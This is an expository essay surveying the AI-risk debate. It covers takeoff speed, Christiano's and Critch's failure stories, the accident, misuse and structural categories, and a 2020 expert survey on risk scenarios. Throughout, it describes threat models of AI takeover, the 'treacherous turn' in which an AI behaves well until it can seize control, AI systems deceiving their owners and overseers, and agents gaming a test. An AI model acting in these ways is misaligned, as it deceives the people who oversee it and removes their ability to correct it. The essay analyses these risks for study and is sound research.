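Garfinkel found the older arguments quite convincing when he first read them, but by 2020 he thought several steps failed or needed more work. He also thought the arguments relied too much on simple thought experiments and abstract ideas such as "optimisation power". He was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but they were too short for him to feel comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers because of them. He did not conclude that the risk was low, and he still considered AI safety and governance among the best areas to work in, partly because they were neglected and he knew of no sure way to improve the distant future.

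The philosopher William MacAskill said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people concerned about AI no longer relied on Bostrom's arguments. Sammy Martin, a LessWrong writer, replied in 2020 that these people had become less confident about a sudden jump but had kept the basic assumptions.

Martin's main evidence was that Christiano and MIRI still agreed that progress would be extremely rapid once AI could do everything people can do, including AI research. They disagreed mainly about the period before that point. In Martin's view, the old argument for an intelligence explosion identified a point by which progress must be fast, but did not show that it would be slow until then.

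A comment under Adamczewski's essay supports this reading. Some early writers worried that an AI that rewrote itself might not keep its original values, and such a change in values can happen at any speed. But the supposedly newer worry about arms races makes most sense if people expect a sudden gain for whoever gets there first. So the age of an argument doesn't reliably show whether it depends on a jump.

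Martin was right that much of the older argument survived, but the parts that weakened were important. Researchers can agree that human-level AI would improve itself very quickly and still disagree about whether people would have useful experience with dangerous systems by then. Bostrom's estimate of the risk depended heavily on whether people would have that experience.

To make the disagreement more concrete, Martin proposed listing the abilities that AI still lacked. His list came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and included humanlike language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action and managing one's own thinking. An AI with three of these would be quite capable on Christiano's view and much less so on MIRI's. Language models later became useful well before they could accumulate knowledge on the job as people do, which is modest evidence for Christiano's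 view.

Martin also explained why a jump would matter for safety research even if the whole takeoff took just as long. Suppose people can reliably check an AI up to 50% more capable than the best AI helping them. To oversee a system ten times as capable as today's, they would need six steps (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4), with each system helping to check the next. A jump would skip the intermediate systems that gradual progress provides.

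Martin nevertheless thought total time mattered more than smoothness. Someone replied that total time had little influence on which research was worth doing, whereas a jump could make some safety methods useless. Both points apply to the six steps, since people need the intermediate systems but would have only a week to check each one if all six arrived in six weeks.

### Whether people would notice and fix the problems

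In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Hanson and Adam Gleave, who were all fairly optimistic that people would make AI safe without a special effort by those most worried about the distant future. Shah summarised the interviews in the Alignment Newsletter. All four researchers thought jumps relatively unlikely, and expected researchers to understand the problem better as AI improved and then try to solve it.

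Shah estimated that, without that special effort, there was about a 90% chance that AI would *not* cause an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff were discontinuous, though he was much less sure of this figure. Together, these figures imply that he thought a discontinuous takeoff was at most about 14% likely (0.10 ÷ 0.70). Someone who accepted the 70% figure but gave such a takeoff a 50% chance would have to put the overall risk at 35% or more. The likelihood of a jump therefore still had a large effect on how worried people should be, even though the newer arguments did not require one.

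Shah's optimism came mainly from expecting warning signs that AI researchers would not ignore, since nobody wants to build a misaligned AI. He was also less worried than most about competition. He reasoned that a developer that hurries gains a little more power but slightly increases the chance that everyone dies, a bad trade even for a selfish developer. He acknowledged that this argument was weaker if developers disagreed about the danger. A company that considers the risk negligible will hurry, and a more cautious rival then has to decide whether to let it win.

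Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He began from the idea that few things can be that harmful, because if a hundred separate dangers each removed 10% of the future's value, less than a ten-thousandth would remain (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003). He also thought that the problem might not exist, that a modest effort might solve it, or that people might agree not to build the dangerous systems.

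Several readers objected that his starting point concerned value rather than probability. One compared it to falling from a 90-storey building, where nearly all the hope lies in cases with a net below, but this does not make a net likely. Focusing on cases where the future could still go well may be a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it gives little reassurance about what will happen.

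Gleave thought there was roughly a 10% chance that safety was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggested, in which any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. He would have been more worried if he had seen more signs of an arms race, or better evidence that trained systems develop their own goals. Christiano said he might change his mind if an AI attempted a treacherous turn and failed. The Hugging Face attack is not a clear example of this, because the agents seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting control.

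The optimistic argument is weakest at the step from noticing a problem to fixing it. One reader of the newsletter thought machine-learning researchers tended to try fixes until something appeared to work. Shah agreed that his view depended on researchers finding real solutions rather than quick patches. In Christiano's scenarios, a patch can be worse than nothing because it removes the visible failures and leaves the systems that are better at hiding. Companies and countries that stop to look for the cause may fall behind. By the time they agree that a system is dangerous, they may depend on it too much to switch it off.

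Another reader described how this might happen over decades, with no sudden jump and plenty of warning. AI accidents keep getting worse, but nobody can find a reliable solution, or the safe systems are much less powerful than the unsafe ones. Each accident starts a bitter political argument. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up because they think smarter AI will help solve the problem. Eventually one accident is too large to recover from.

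Shah thought nobody had a good detailed explanation of why gradual misalignment would not happen, or of how people would fix it. His confidence rested mostly on a general faith that humanity would deal with it. That is a reasonable basis for expecting people to try, but it is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

### The missing rebuttals

On 21 April 2019, fourteen months after Christiano and AI Impacts published their arguments, a LessWrong user asked why no established researcher had written a full reply. The longer no reply came, the less likely the user thought it was that supporters of a fast takeoff were right.

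Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that its researchers had not had time to write one. He did not want anyone to take their silence as agreement with Christiano or as a sign that they thought the question unimportant. Some of them suspected that the world might already have enough hardware for very powerful AI and lacked only the right program. They also thought AGI was more likely to depend on new insights. In what he called an "unfair caricature", Bensinger compared the two sides to people arguing about a nuclear bomb before they understood nuclear physics, with one side picturing improved TNT and the other a small sun.

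Soares had clarified earlier, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, that he thought "discontinuity" usually misdescribed his view. He expected different groups to build AI in different ways, and some new designs to improve much more steeply than existing ones. One of them might "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon" soon after its developers finished it. Grace replied that she had always used "discontinuity" to mean a new system that was much better than the previous one. The system Soares described would count, so the two disagreed less about the meaning of the word than Soares suggested.

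Lukas Gloor's *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019) suggested that the ability to learn well might have a threshold, though Gloor stressed that he was not a committed supporter of a fast takeoff. If a thousand copies of a twelve-year-old spent a thousand years reading the internet, they might produce nothing useful, because they would not know which ideas to trust or how to divide the work. Copies of the same person at nineteen might succeed. Gloor found it plausible that a fairly sharp change occurs somewhere between those ages.

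He also argued that a smooth curve could have much the same effect as a jump, because developers release new systems only every so often. Systems released two months apart differ by about 12% if capability doubles once a year, but by a factor of about twenty if it doubles every two weeks. In the second case, a rival two months behind would face something like a jump even though progress had stayed on trend. The argument holds even if Christiano is right about continuity, provided he is wrong about how steep progress will be.

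MIRI's longer reply came more than two years later, when Yudkowsky (2021) commented on Christiano's essay section by section.

### The sudden view in 2025

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that takeoff would be much like the one Yudkowsky described in 2008. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expected language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He thought language models would never get that far, and that a small group would eventually discover a very different kind of AI that learned more like a brain.

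Byrnes's main evidence was the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he considered a fairly uniform learning system, simple enough for a small part of the genome to describe. Humans have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change in its basic design. He concluded that there was a relatively simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody yet understood.

Byrnes expected the new kind of AI to look unimpressive for most of its development, because it would have to learn almost everything for itself instead of imitating human writing. Once it became impressive, he thought researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Others who expect a fast takeoff have estimated that the same step would take millions of person-years. Byrnes guessed that this step would take between zero and two years, and that training might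 require only one consumer graphics card.

He expected recalcitrance, in Bostrom's equation, to be low all the way from the first impressive system to superintelligence. Progress would therefore be very fast even if AI did none of the research. A superintelligence would appear in a world much like today's, probably before anybody had put a weaker version to use, and would be able to take over. This restores most of what the older argument lost, including the decisive advantage and the lack of useful practice with weaker systems.

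Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered much as Christiano would have. Greenblatt argued that a weaker version of the new method would come first, and that people would probably combine it with language models, so its effects might blend into existing trends. Developers with huge data centres could also use an inefficient version long before anyone could run an efficient one on a single graphics card. Greenblatt expected these earlier systems to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the single-card version arrived.

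Byrnes replied to this kind of argument by saying that gradual progress requires a bottleneck, something that keeps the new AI from becoming superintelligent for years after it becomes useful. He could not think of one. Computing power is an obvious candidate. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. An artificial network that stored each connection as a one-byte number would need 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times as much as a consumer graphics card has. But nobody knows how many of those connections an artificial version would need, so the comparison is very rough.

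Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. METR's 2026 estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic counts against this, though METR was very uncertain of the figure. A better kind of AI could still appear, but the estimate makes it less likely to arrive in a world like that of 2025, because existing systems might help to discover it, compete with it and improve defences against it. Byrnes doubted that they would help much, since he thought a superintelligence could outwit every weaker system.

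Another critic thought Byrnes underestimated how long an AI would need human industry. If people stopped working, the electricity grid would fail within days, and the AI would lose power. Byrnes imagined one AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, which could collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses. Even if this worked eventually, people would have more chances to stop an AI that needs months or years to become independent than one that can win in an afternoon.

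Yudkowsky and Soares restated the older view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same year. Soares told a journalist that the chance of catastrophe was above 95%. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book and thought its conclusions were "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several arguments would be enough to support them.

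Readers disagreed about whether the book's argument needed an intelligence explosion. One said that among the most useful things he learned from the book was how its central case worked without one. Another replied that without a rapid, local takeoff, people would no longer have only one chance to align the first very powerful AI.

MIRI has another reason to expect a large gap between AI and people that does not depend on a machine improving itself. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire, so an AI that could do everything the best people can do would also do it much faster. But speed alone does not imply a jump. As Garfinkel pointed out to Lempel and colleagues, AI may already be better than people at most tasks by the time one system can do them all. Other very capable AI would then already exist when that system appeared.

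Even if progress is gradual, some generation of AI would be the first that could take over if it tried. Developers would have tested systems almost as capable, which is a great advantage over Bostrom's scenario of a sudden jump. But those tests would still be an uncertain guide, because an AI might behave well only until it was capable enough to take over, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

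More time would help with this problem whether or not there is a jump. In response to *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill, who had criticised the book, wrote that having the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable.

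## Why these failures count as misalignment and not misuse

If AI becomes powerful gradually and in many places, misuse should become a bigger worry. Misuse played only a small part in Bostrom's argument, but on Christiano's view many people will own capable AI for years while it still does what they want, and some of them will want to hurt others. Yet neither story in *What failure looks like* is about people who set out to do harm. The companies, police forces and armies in these stories mostly want ordinary things from AI and end up with something else.

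These failures count as misalignment partly because of the subject Christiano chose. He presents the two stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which leaves out whatever could go wrong if researchers solve it. So his essay isn't evidence that misuse is the smaller danger. An AI that reliably does what its operators want would also help a terrorist who operated it. If researchers solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, as Christiano expected, people are more likely to face the dangers of obedient AI than the ones he described.

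### How Christiano sorted other scenarios

Wei Dai doubted that any single story, however broad, could cover most of the risk from AI, and replied to the essay with five more. Christiano thought that two of them would worsen the failures he had described and that the other three were different problems.

Two of the aggravating factors were the sudden jump that Bostrom had expected and the merging of AI-run companies until one AI controls a country's economy. Dai still found a sudden jump quite plausible, for example if the world had already built a large stock of computer chips when researchers found the last missing piece of the design. Christiano grouped both factors with war and people not paying attention. He wanted to describe failure under something like normal conditions, so that readers could separate doubts about a fast takeoff from doubts about whether there was any risk.

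Christiano set aside three scenarios that he did not think were about intent alignment as such, though he expected aligned AI to help people deal with them. In one, AI-powered propaganda leaves everybody effectively insane. In another, groups of people settle the universe with their AIs' help, and each builds its own idea of a perfect society. The AIs don't protect people from bad reasoning about what is worth wanting, so some of these societies are terrible and others fall far short of what they could have been. In the third, AI systems fix their values too early, perhaps because fixed values make it easier to merge with other systems or resist manipulation. The values come from people, but in a form they would have rejected after more thought.

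Dai would almost have sorted these dangers the other way round. The ability of AI systems to merge seemed to him a separate problem from intent alignment, while mind-destroying propaganda looked like an extreme case of Christiano's first story, in which AI gets people what they can measure. He also asked whether anyone should act differently because a danger belonged to one group or the other.

One way to check Christiano's sorting is to ask whether the danger would remain if every AI tried to do what its operators wanted. Merging would be much less dangerous, since Dai's scenario ends in catastrophe only because the merged AI turns on people. Propaganda would still be dangerous, because if two political parties each told an AI to win votes and both AIs obeyed, voters might still become unable to tell what is true.

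Christiano's sorting mostly passes this test, but Dai was right that propaganda can also come from a failure of intent alignment. Suppose a charity trains an AI to spread accurate health advice and scores it by how many people share its messages. The AI might learn that frightening people with false stories works best. Its messages could mislead patients as much as the parties' messages mislead voters, but only the charity's AI is doing something its operators did not intend. This partly answers Dai's practical question. Research on intent alignment could prevent the charity's mistake, but stopping the parties would take something like an election law or a truce.

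Dai then realised he had misread the essay. He had taken "failure" to mean any failure to prevent harm from AI, and had missed the sentence that limited it to intent alignment, partly because a website bug had spoiled the formatting. But he still worried that if a writer told one vivid story without strongly emphasising that it was one risk among many, readers might remember it as the main danger, or the only one. His own misreading is some evidence for this, since he knew the subject far better than most readers.

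### Whose intentions the AI carries out

A more substantive reason to call these failures misalignment is that the AI systems in Christiano's stories end up carrying out nobody's intentions. Misuse requires somebody whose harmful intentions the AI carries out. Some people do well for a while, such as a company's owners who get rich while its AI cheats customers, but when they try to use the money, their AI advisers deceive them too. Similarly, an automated army would ignore a general who wanted to stage a coup just as it would ignore a loyal one.

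The argument is much weaker for the middle of each story. Christiano expected reasonable people to disagree about whether the long-term purposes of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. At that point, an observer might see only greedy people using better tools. He also expected many people to sympathise with the AI systems, so the final breakdown might look like a war between groups of people. In his view, it would differ from an ordinary war because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards.

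Fast progress and competition make these failures more likely, but they don't cause the underlying fault, which is that the AI has the wrong goal. The failures therefore still count as misalignment. Fast progress leaves developers less time to discover the fault, and competition gives them a reason not to look for it.

But a cause that only makes failure more likely can still be the most important one to address. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could develop AI on their own land as slowly as they liked, but in the real world whoever moves faster tends to end up with more of the resources. He immediately qualified the claim that competition is the only reason, because most people want nicer things next year even without rivals, and guessed that without competition the problem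 might be a third as large.

On that guess, competition accounts for about two-thirds of the danger. If ice caused two-thirds of a city's crashes, gritting the roads might help more than inspecting everyone's brakes. Someone who classified dangers by their largest cause could reasonably put both of Christiano's stories under competition.

### Ngo's six arguments

In January 2019, Richard Ngo attended a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. He was struck by how differently the participants explained why AI safety mattered. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he described six arguments and claimed that a person could accept any one of them without accepting the others.

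Three of the arguments are about AI systems with the wrong goals. In the oldest, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI maximises some quantity and improves too quickly for anyone to correct it. The second is that people might know exactly what they want from a superintelligent system but not how to build one that tries to do it. The third, which Ngo credited to Christiano, is that people could gradually lose control to competing AI systems, even without a breakthrough in understanding intelligence. Gradual progress weakens only the oldest argument, which helps explain why misalignment stayed central after many researchers stopped expecting a sudden jump in capabilities.

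Ngo's fourth argument is that no human is safe. Even a very kind person might use absolute power badly, or change so much that their earlier self would be horrified. Ngo imagined running his own brain for a billion years, and thought his values would very probably shift radically. He credited Dai with drawing attention to this problem, which also causes the failure in Dai's story about badly planned utopias.

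On the fifth argument, Ngo wrote that misuse could be catastrophic even if AI always carried out people's intentions as well as it could. An AI that was very good at research might invent terrible weapons before countries had learned to restrain one another. A government might use automated surveillance and policing to make its rule permanent. Hackers might attack the AI systems that run power grids, for instance by corrupting the data those systems learn from.

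Ngo also counted mistakes by obedient systems as misuse. A software bug might ruin a project to cool the climate, or researchers might invent something that accidentally killed everyone. This use of the word is broader than usual because it covers harm that nobody intended.

The sixth argument is that AI will change the world so much that learning to influence the result could be very valuable. It does not depend on whether the main danger is misalignment or misuse. Ngo reported Garfinkel's objection that the argument also requires a feasible way to influence the long-term outcome, which people living through the Industrial Revolution may not have had.

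Ngo was uneasy about having so many arguments for one conclusion. If people keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it, they may have started with the conclusion. This is a fair challenge to the researchers who no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still worried about misalignment.

Ngo replied with an analogy he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people might have feared that somebody would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be far larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. They would have been right to worry, even though their reasons differed. A real danger can prompt many different arguments, but false alarms can too, so each argument still has to be judged on its own merits.

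### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (February 2019), the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. An accident, in this division, is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and hits something. Misaligned AI would therefore usually count as an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories directed attention to the last step before the harm and away from the incentives that led to it.

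According to one prominent account of how the First World War began in 1914, European armies depended on railway timetables so tightly coordinated that each country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. But if the account is right, the railways helped cause a war even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

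Their second example was a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

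Zwetsloot and Dafoe would decide whether a risk is structural by asking what happens if one person behaves differently. If a single terrorist gives up, an attack may never happen. When the risk is structural, it stays about the same, just as a steep slope of loose snow will probproduce an avalanche whether or not a particular skier crosses it. The Uber case falls in between. A more cautious engineer might have left the emergency braking system on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

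They thought the structural risk analysts had described most clearly was AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, which is also the risk least like Christiano's stories. A country usually feels safe from a nuclear attack if it could still strike back afterward. If AI helped its enemies find its submarines and missile launchers, even a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would have made nuclear war more likely without disobeying anyone, and the war might not involve any AI weapons.

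This view affects who should work on the problem. Programmers can make a self-driving car's vision more reliable, but social scientists and historians know more about how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them. The remedies also differ, because one company or country cannot remove the pressure that its rivals create. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to protect the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals sometimes cooperate.

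Later writers found it hard to keep these categories separate. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) adds a fourth category, "agential" risk, for AI systems that act on their own to achieve goals. This separates an AI with a harmful goal from one that breaks down, both of which had been classed as "accidents". But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

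Researchers also disagreed about whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to calling a catastrophe an accident when somebody had been negligent. Suppose a company releases an AI after its own engineers have warned that the tests were inadequate. Any harm would not be deliberate, but calling it an accident may make it sound like bad luck. Rohin Shah did not think the word excused anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was the one that suggested nobody in particular was at fault.

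One writer who had used these categories later decided they mostly added confusion. Bad intentions, incompetence and incentives often all contribute to a disaster, and it is rarely clear which contributed most.

### Grace's businessman

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) distinguished three kinds of bad outcome. Misuse is one that the people involved wanted, misalignment is one that the AI wanted and its creators did not, and an accident is one that those in power did not want but that happened because of an error. She gave an example in which these categories are particularly hard to separate.

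Her example is a man named Bob who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years and use all the universe's resources to keep certain twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. Bob probably buys the AI anyway, just as companies buy petrol vehicles even when their owners believe climate change will be a catastrophe.

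Grace thought Bob's case could be misuse, since he knowingly preferred a thriving business to a good future for humanity. But the strange values that win in the end are the AI's, so it could also be misalignment. Lawmakers who never meant to let people like Bob decide the future might call it an accident. The outcome depended on both Bob's choice and the AI's values, and Grace considered this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

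If misuse means harm that someone causes on purpose, though, Bob is not really misusing the AI. He expects the harm but does not want it, and would presumably be happier if his business could thrive without it. His choice also makes almost no difference, because if a million business owners receive the same offer and only Bob refuses, AI systems still end up controlling practically everything. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the main cause is structural.

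But the example also shows why intent alignment matters. If Bob's AI sincerely wanted what he wanted, he could have his thriving business without losing the future. The bargain is so bad for everyone else because the AI's own goals determine what happens to the universe after Bob dies.

### Four borderline cases

Four simpler cases show where the classifications agree and where they differ. The table applies three of the classifications to these cases, starting with the definitions based on what an AI's operators intend.

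| Case | What the operators intend | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's AI raises profits by deceiving customers | Misuse if the managers want this; misalignment if they don't | Misuse or accident, with competition as a possible structural cause | Misuse, misalignment or a mixture |
| A police system hides crime | Misalignment, unless police chiefs want it hidden | Accident, perhaps with a structural cause | Misalignment if the AI wants this; otherwise an accident |
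| An obedient AI seizes power for a ruler | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| Obedient AIs compete until no human has influence | Neither | Structural risk | No definition fits well |

Suppose an insurance company trains an AI to increase profits, and the AI learns to describe policies so that customers overlook the exclusions. If the managers didn't intend this, it is misalignment at first. If they find out and keep it, it becomes misuse, even though the software hasn't changed. If they suspect it but avoid finding out, they are negligent in roughly the way Krueger had in mind.

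Christiano's argument does not depend on what these managers know, because he expected AI systems to eventually deceive their owners too. That prediction could be wrong. If companies learned to build AI that cheated customers but was always honest with its owners, his first story would describe a small group of people misusing AI to enrich themselves.

Whether the police case is misalignment or misuse depends on whose intentions count. The mayor wants less crime, but a chief whose promotion depends on the figures may be content with fewer reported crimes. A system that hides crime then does what the chief wants but fails the mayor and the residents.

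The ruler's seizure of power is misuse under all three classifications, and better intent alignment would make the seizure easier. But if the AI obeys the ruler only until it controls the country, this is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and the ruler is another operator the AI has deceived. People living under the new government could not easily tell the two cases apart.

### Whether obedient systems can fail together

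The fourth case was the subject of a long dispute in 2021. On 31 March, Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies might not prevent a catastrophe, because other systems could take their place.

Critch explained this with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. People at the front and back may change places, but the group still gets there. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. It might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it.

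His main example of a dangerous process is the "production web". It begins with software that helps managers run companies more profitably. Firms that do not let it take over more decisions fall behind those that do. Highly automated firms then trade mostly with one another, replace their remaining workers on generous terms, and stop using banks because banks are too slow. Regulators can no longer trace the money. People receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that the companies are harming anyone, and even their directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. People eventually die out because the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need.

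Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and survive. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. He thought people should try to align individual systems and also reduce the pressure to compete.

Christiano replied that the systems in this story were plainly misaligned. He asked why an AI that was trying to benefit a company's shareholders would leave them with nothing. Such an AI could explain to the directors what was happening. If people were running out of food and oxygen, it would work as hard to provide those as it had to build factories.

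Critch answered that the directors would already have told the AI to stop consulting them. Regular meetings would keep the AI close to what the directors wanted but would make the company slower than its rivals. The AI might warn them that it could drift from their wishes without the meetings, and they might tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to slow down, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement, and competition law might discourage them from trying.

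He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. To show why "almost aligned" might not be good enough, he pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This comparison assumes that small errors accumulate uncorrected, but an AI close enough to what people wanted might help them correct the remaining errors. Critch considered this possibility and doubted that it would work over a wide range of starting points.

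Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its directors happy with each decision while moving further and further from what they want a typical example of misalignment. One participant suggested that the disagreement was about how much effort the meetings would take. If a few people could keep the AI on course in a couple of days, it would have been only slightly misaligned at the start, and competition would be mostly to blame for what followed. If keeping it on course took a large part of the effort of training it, Christiano's description would be more accurate.

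Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much an owner would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an owner who reinvests 95% of her income while the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, her share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is closer to a third (10,000^(0.95/0.99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69). Either way, she would be thousands of times richer than before, so competition alone would take a very long time to remove her influence. Critch was more worried about the early years, when a small advantage in speed might let one group dominate another before either recognised the danger.

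Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. The United States, its main allies and China produced about 40% of the world's output, so there were few enough of them to negotiate and they could afford to slow down. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they and everyone around them were about to die, which would give them a stronger motive to act than most governments have on climate change. He granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably would not.

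These replies greatly weaken the production web as an example of failure with intent-aligned AI. Another of Critch's stories, about war, is a better example. Two countries build systems to detect an attack and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everybody. Leaving the final decision to people does not help if the system has misinformed them and they have orders to retaliate.

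One participant changed this story so that the AI systems do try to help their leaders but are bad at bargaining. They sincerely advise each government that a threat of automatic retaliation will keep it safe, and both governments agree. Shulman doubted that leaders would trust nuclear weapons to an AI that was so poor at predicting the result. The participant replied that an AI might do so well in other areas that leaders would assume it was good at this too. The war would then result from incompetence and the threats themselves. Nobody would have intended it and every AI would have tried to obey, so it would be neither misuse nor a failure of intent alignment.

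A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, which he considered similar in many ways. In it, AI systems run factories, design new ones and decide which companies should receive investment, partly based on audits that AI also produces. Christiano assumed that alignment would be somewhat harder than he expected and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected. He still presented the result as a failure of alignment.

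Shah compared the two stories and thought each would be much less plausible if people could either align their AI systems or agree to slow down. The disagreement therefore mattered mostly for what new researchers should work on. Critch wanted more of them to study how AI-run companies and countries could bargain and cooperate, since technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do what they wanted. Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to do this and fail, and he thought alignment research was the easier way to prevent that failure. Shah leaned slightly towards alignment for technical researchers, but guessed that a person's interest in one problem or the other mattered more.

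## How researchers have divided the risk since 2019

By 2020, the proposed AI risk scenarios included Bostrom's sudden takeover, Christiano's two stories, and various accounts of war and misuse, but it was unclear which scenarios experts found most plausible. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations such as MIRI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other one, had occurred.

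### The five scenarios

The second column below gives the survey's definition of each scenario. The last two columns sort the scenarios by how many AI systems are involved and whether the harm comes from misaligned AI or from people.

| Scenario | Defining words | Systems | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One system "with goals that are hostile to humanity" soon becomes capable of "complete world domination" | One | Misaligned AI |
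| *What failure looks like*, Part II | "multiple AIs accidentally being trained to seek influence", which later fail catastrophically | Many | Misaligned AI |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | "AIs pursuing easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about" | Many | Misaligned AI |
| War | "Some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI" | Not specified | People |
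| Misuse | "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors", outside such a war | Not specified | People |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for each of the five, and 25% for "other". If everyone's answers added up to 100%, the five means add up to about 75%, so each was probably close to 15%.

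On that basis, the single-system scenario received about 15%, the two many-system scenarios about 30% together, and war and misuse, which could involve any number of systems, another 30% together. Each of the five scenarios therefore received about 15%. Grouped by the source of the harm, misaligned AI received about 45% and people about 30%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total.

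Respondents' answers varied a lot around these averages. A quarter of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different answer. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. On a scale from 0 (numbers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

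Misalignment may have come out ahead because of how the list was drawn up. Three of the five named scenarios were about misalignment, and they received 45 of the 75 points that went to named scenarios, or three-fifths. People who divided their probability evenly among the five would have produced the same result. If the list had contained one misalignment scenario and separate ones for engineered pandemics, permanent dictatorship and attacks on power grids, an even division would have put misuse ahead. Most respondents clearly did not divide their answers evenly, but the categories on a list may still influence people who are unsure of a number. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose these five because they had received the most attention in earlier discussions, so any bias in the list probably came from the literature.

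War is also hard to classify. The survey's wording attributes it to deliberate human actions, but two governments might fight because each fears falling behind, which would make the war partly a structural risk. If war is counted separately, misuse falls to about 15%.

These shares also don't show how much risk comes from each source. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 1% and attributes four-fifths of it to misuse, while another puts it at 50% and attributes four-fifths to misalignment. On average, they attribute half the risk to each source. But their average probability of a catastrophe from misalignment is about 20%, compared with about 5% for misuse. The respondents' estimates of the total risk did differ this much, ranging from 0.1% to 100% with a median of about 10%, according to Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

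Alexander expected war and misuse to rank higher, because people could do terrible things with AI before anyone built the systems in the more speculative scenarios. The argument that gradual progress makes misuse a bigger worry uses much the same reasoning. He also noticed that respondents tended to worry more about the risks in their own field. People in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical research gave more to misalignment, a difference of roughly 15% against 10%.

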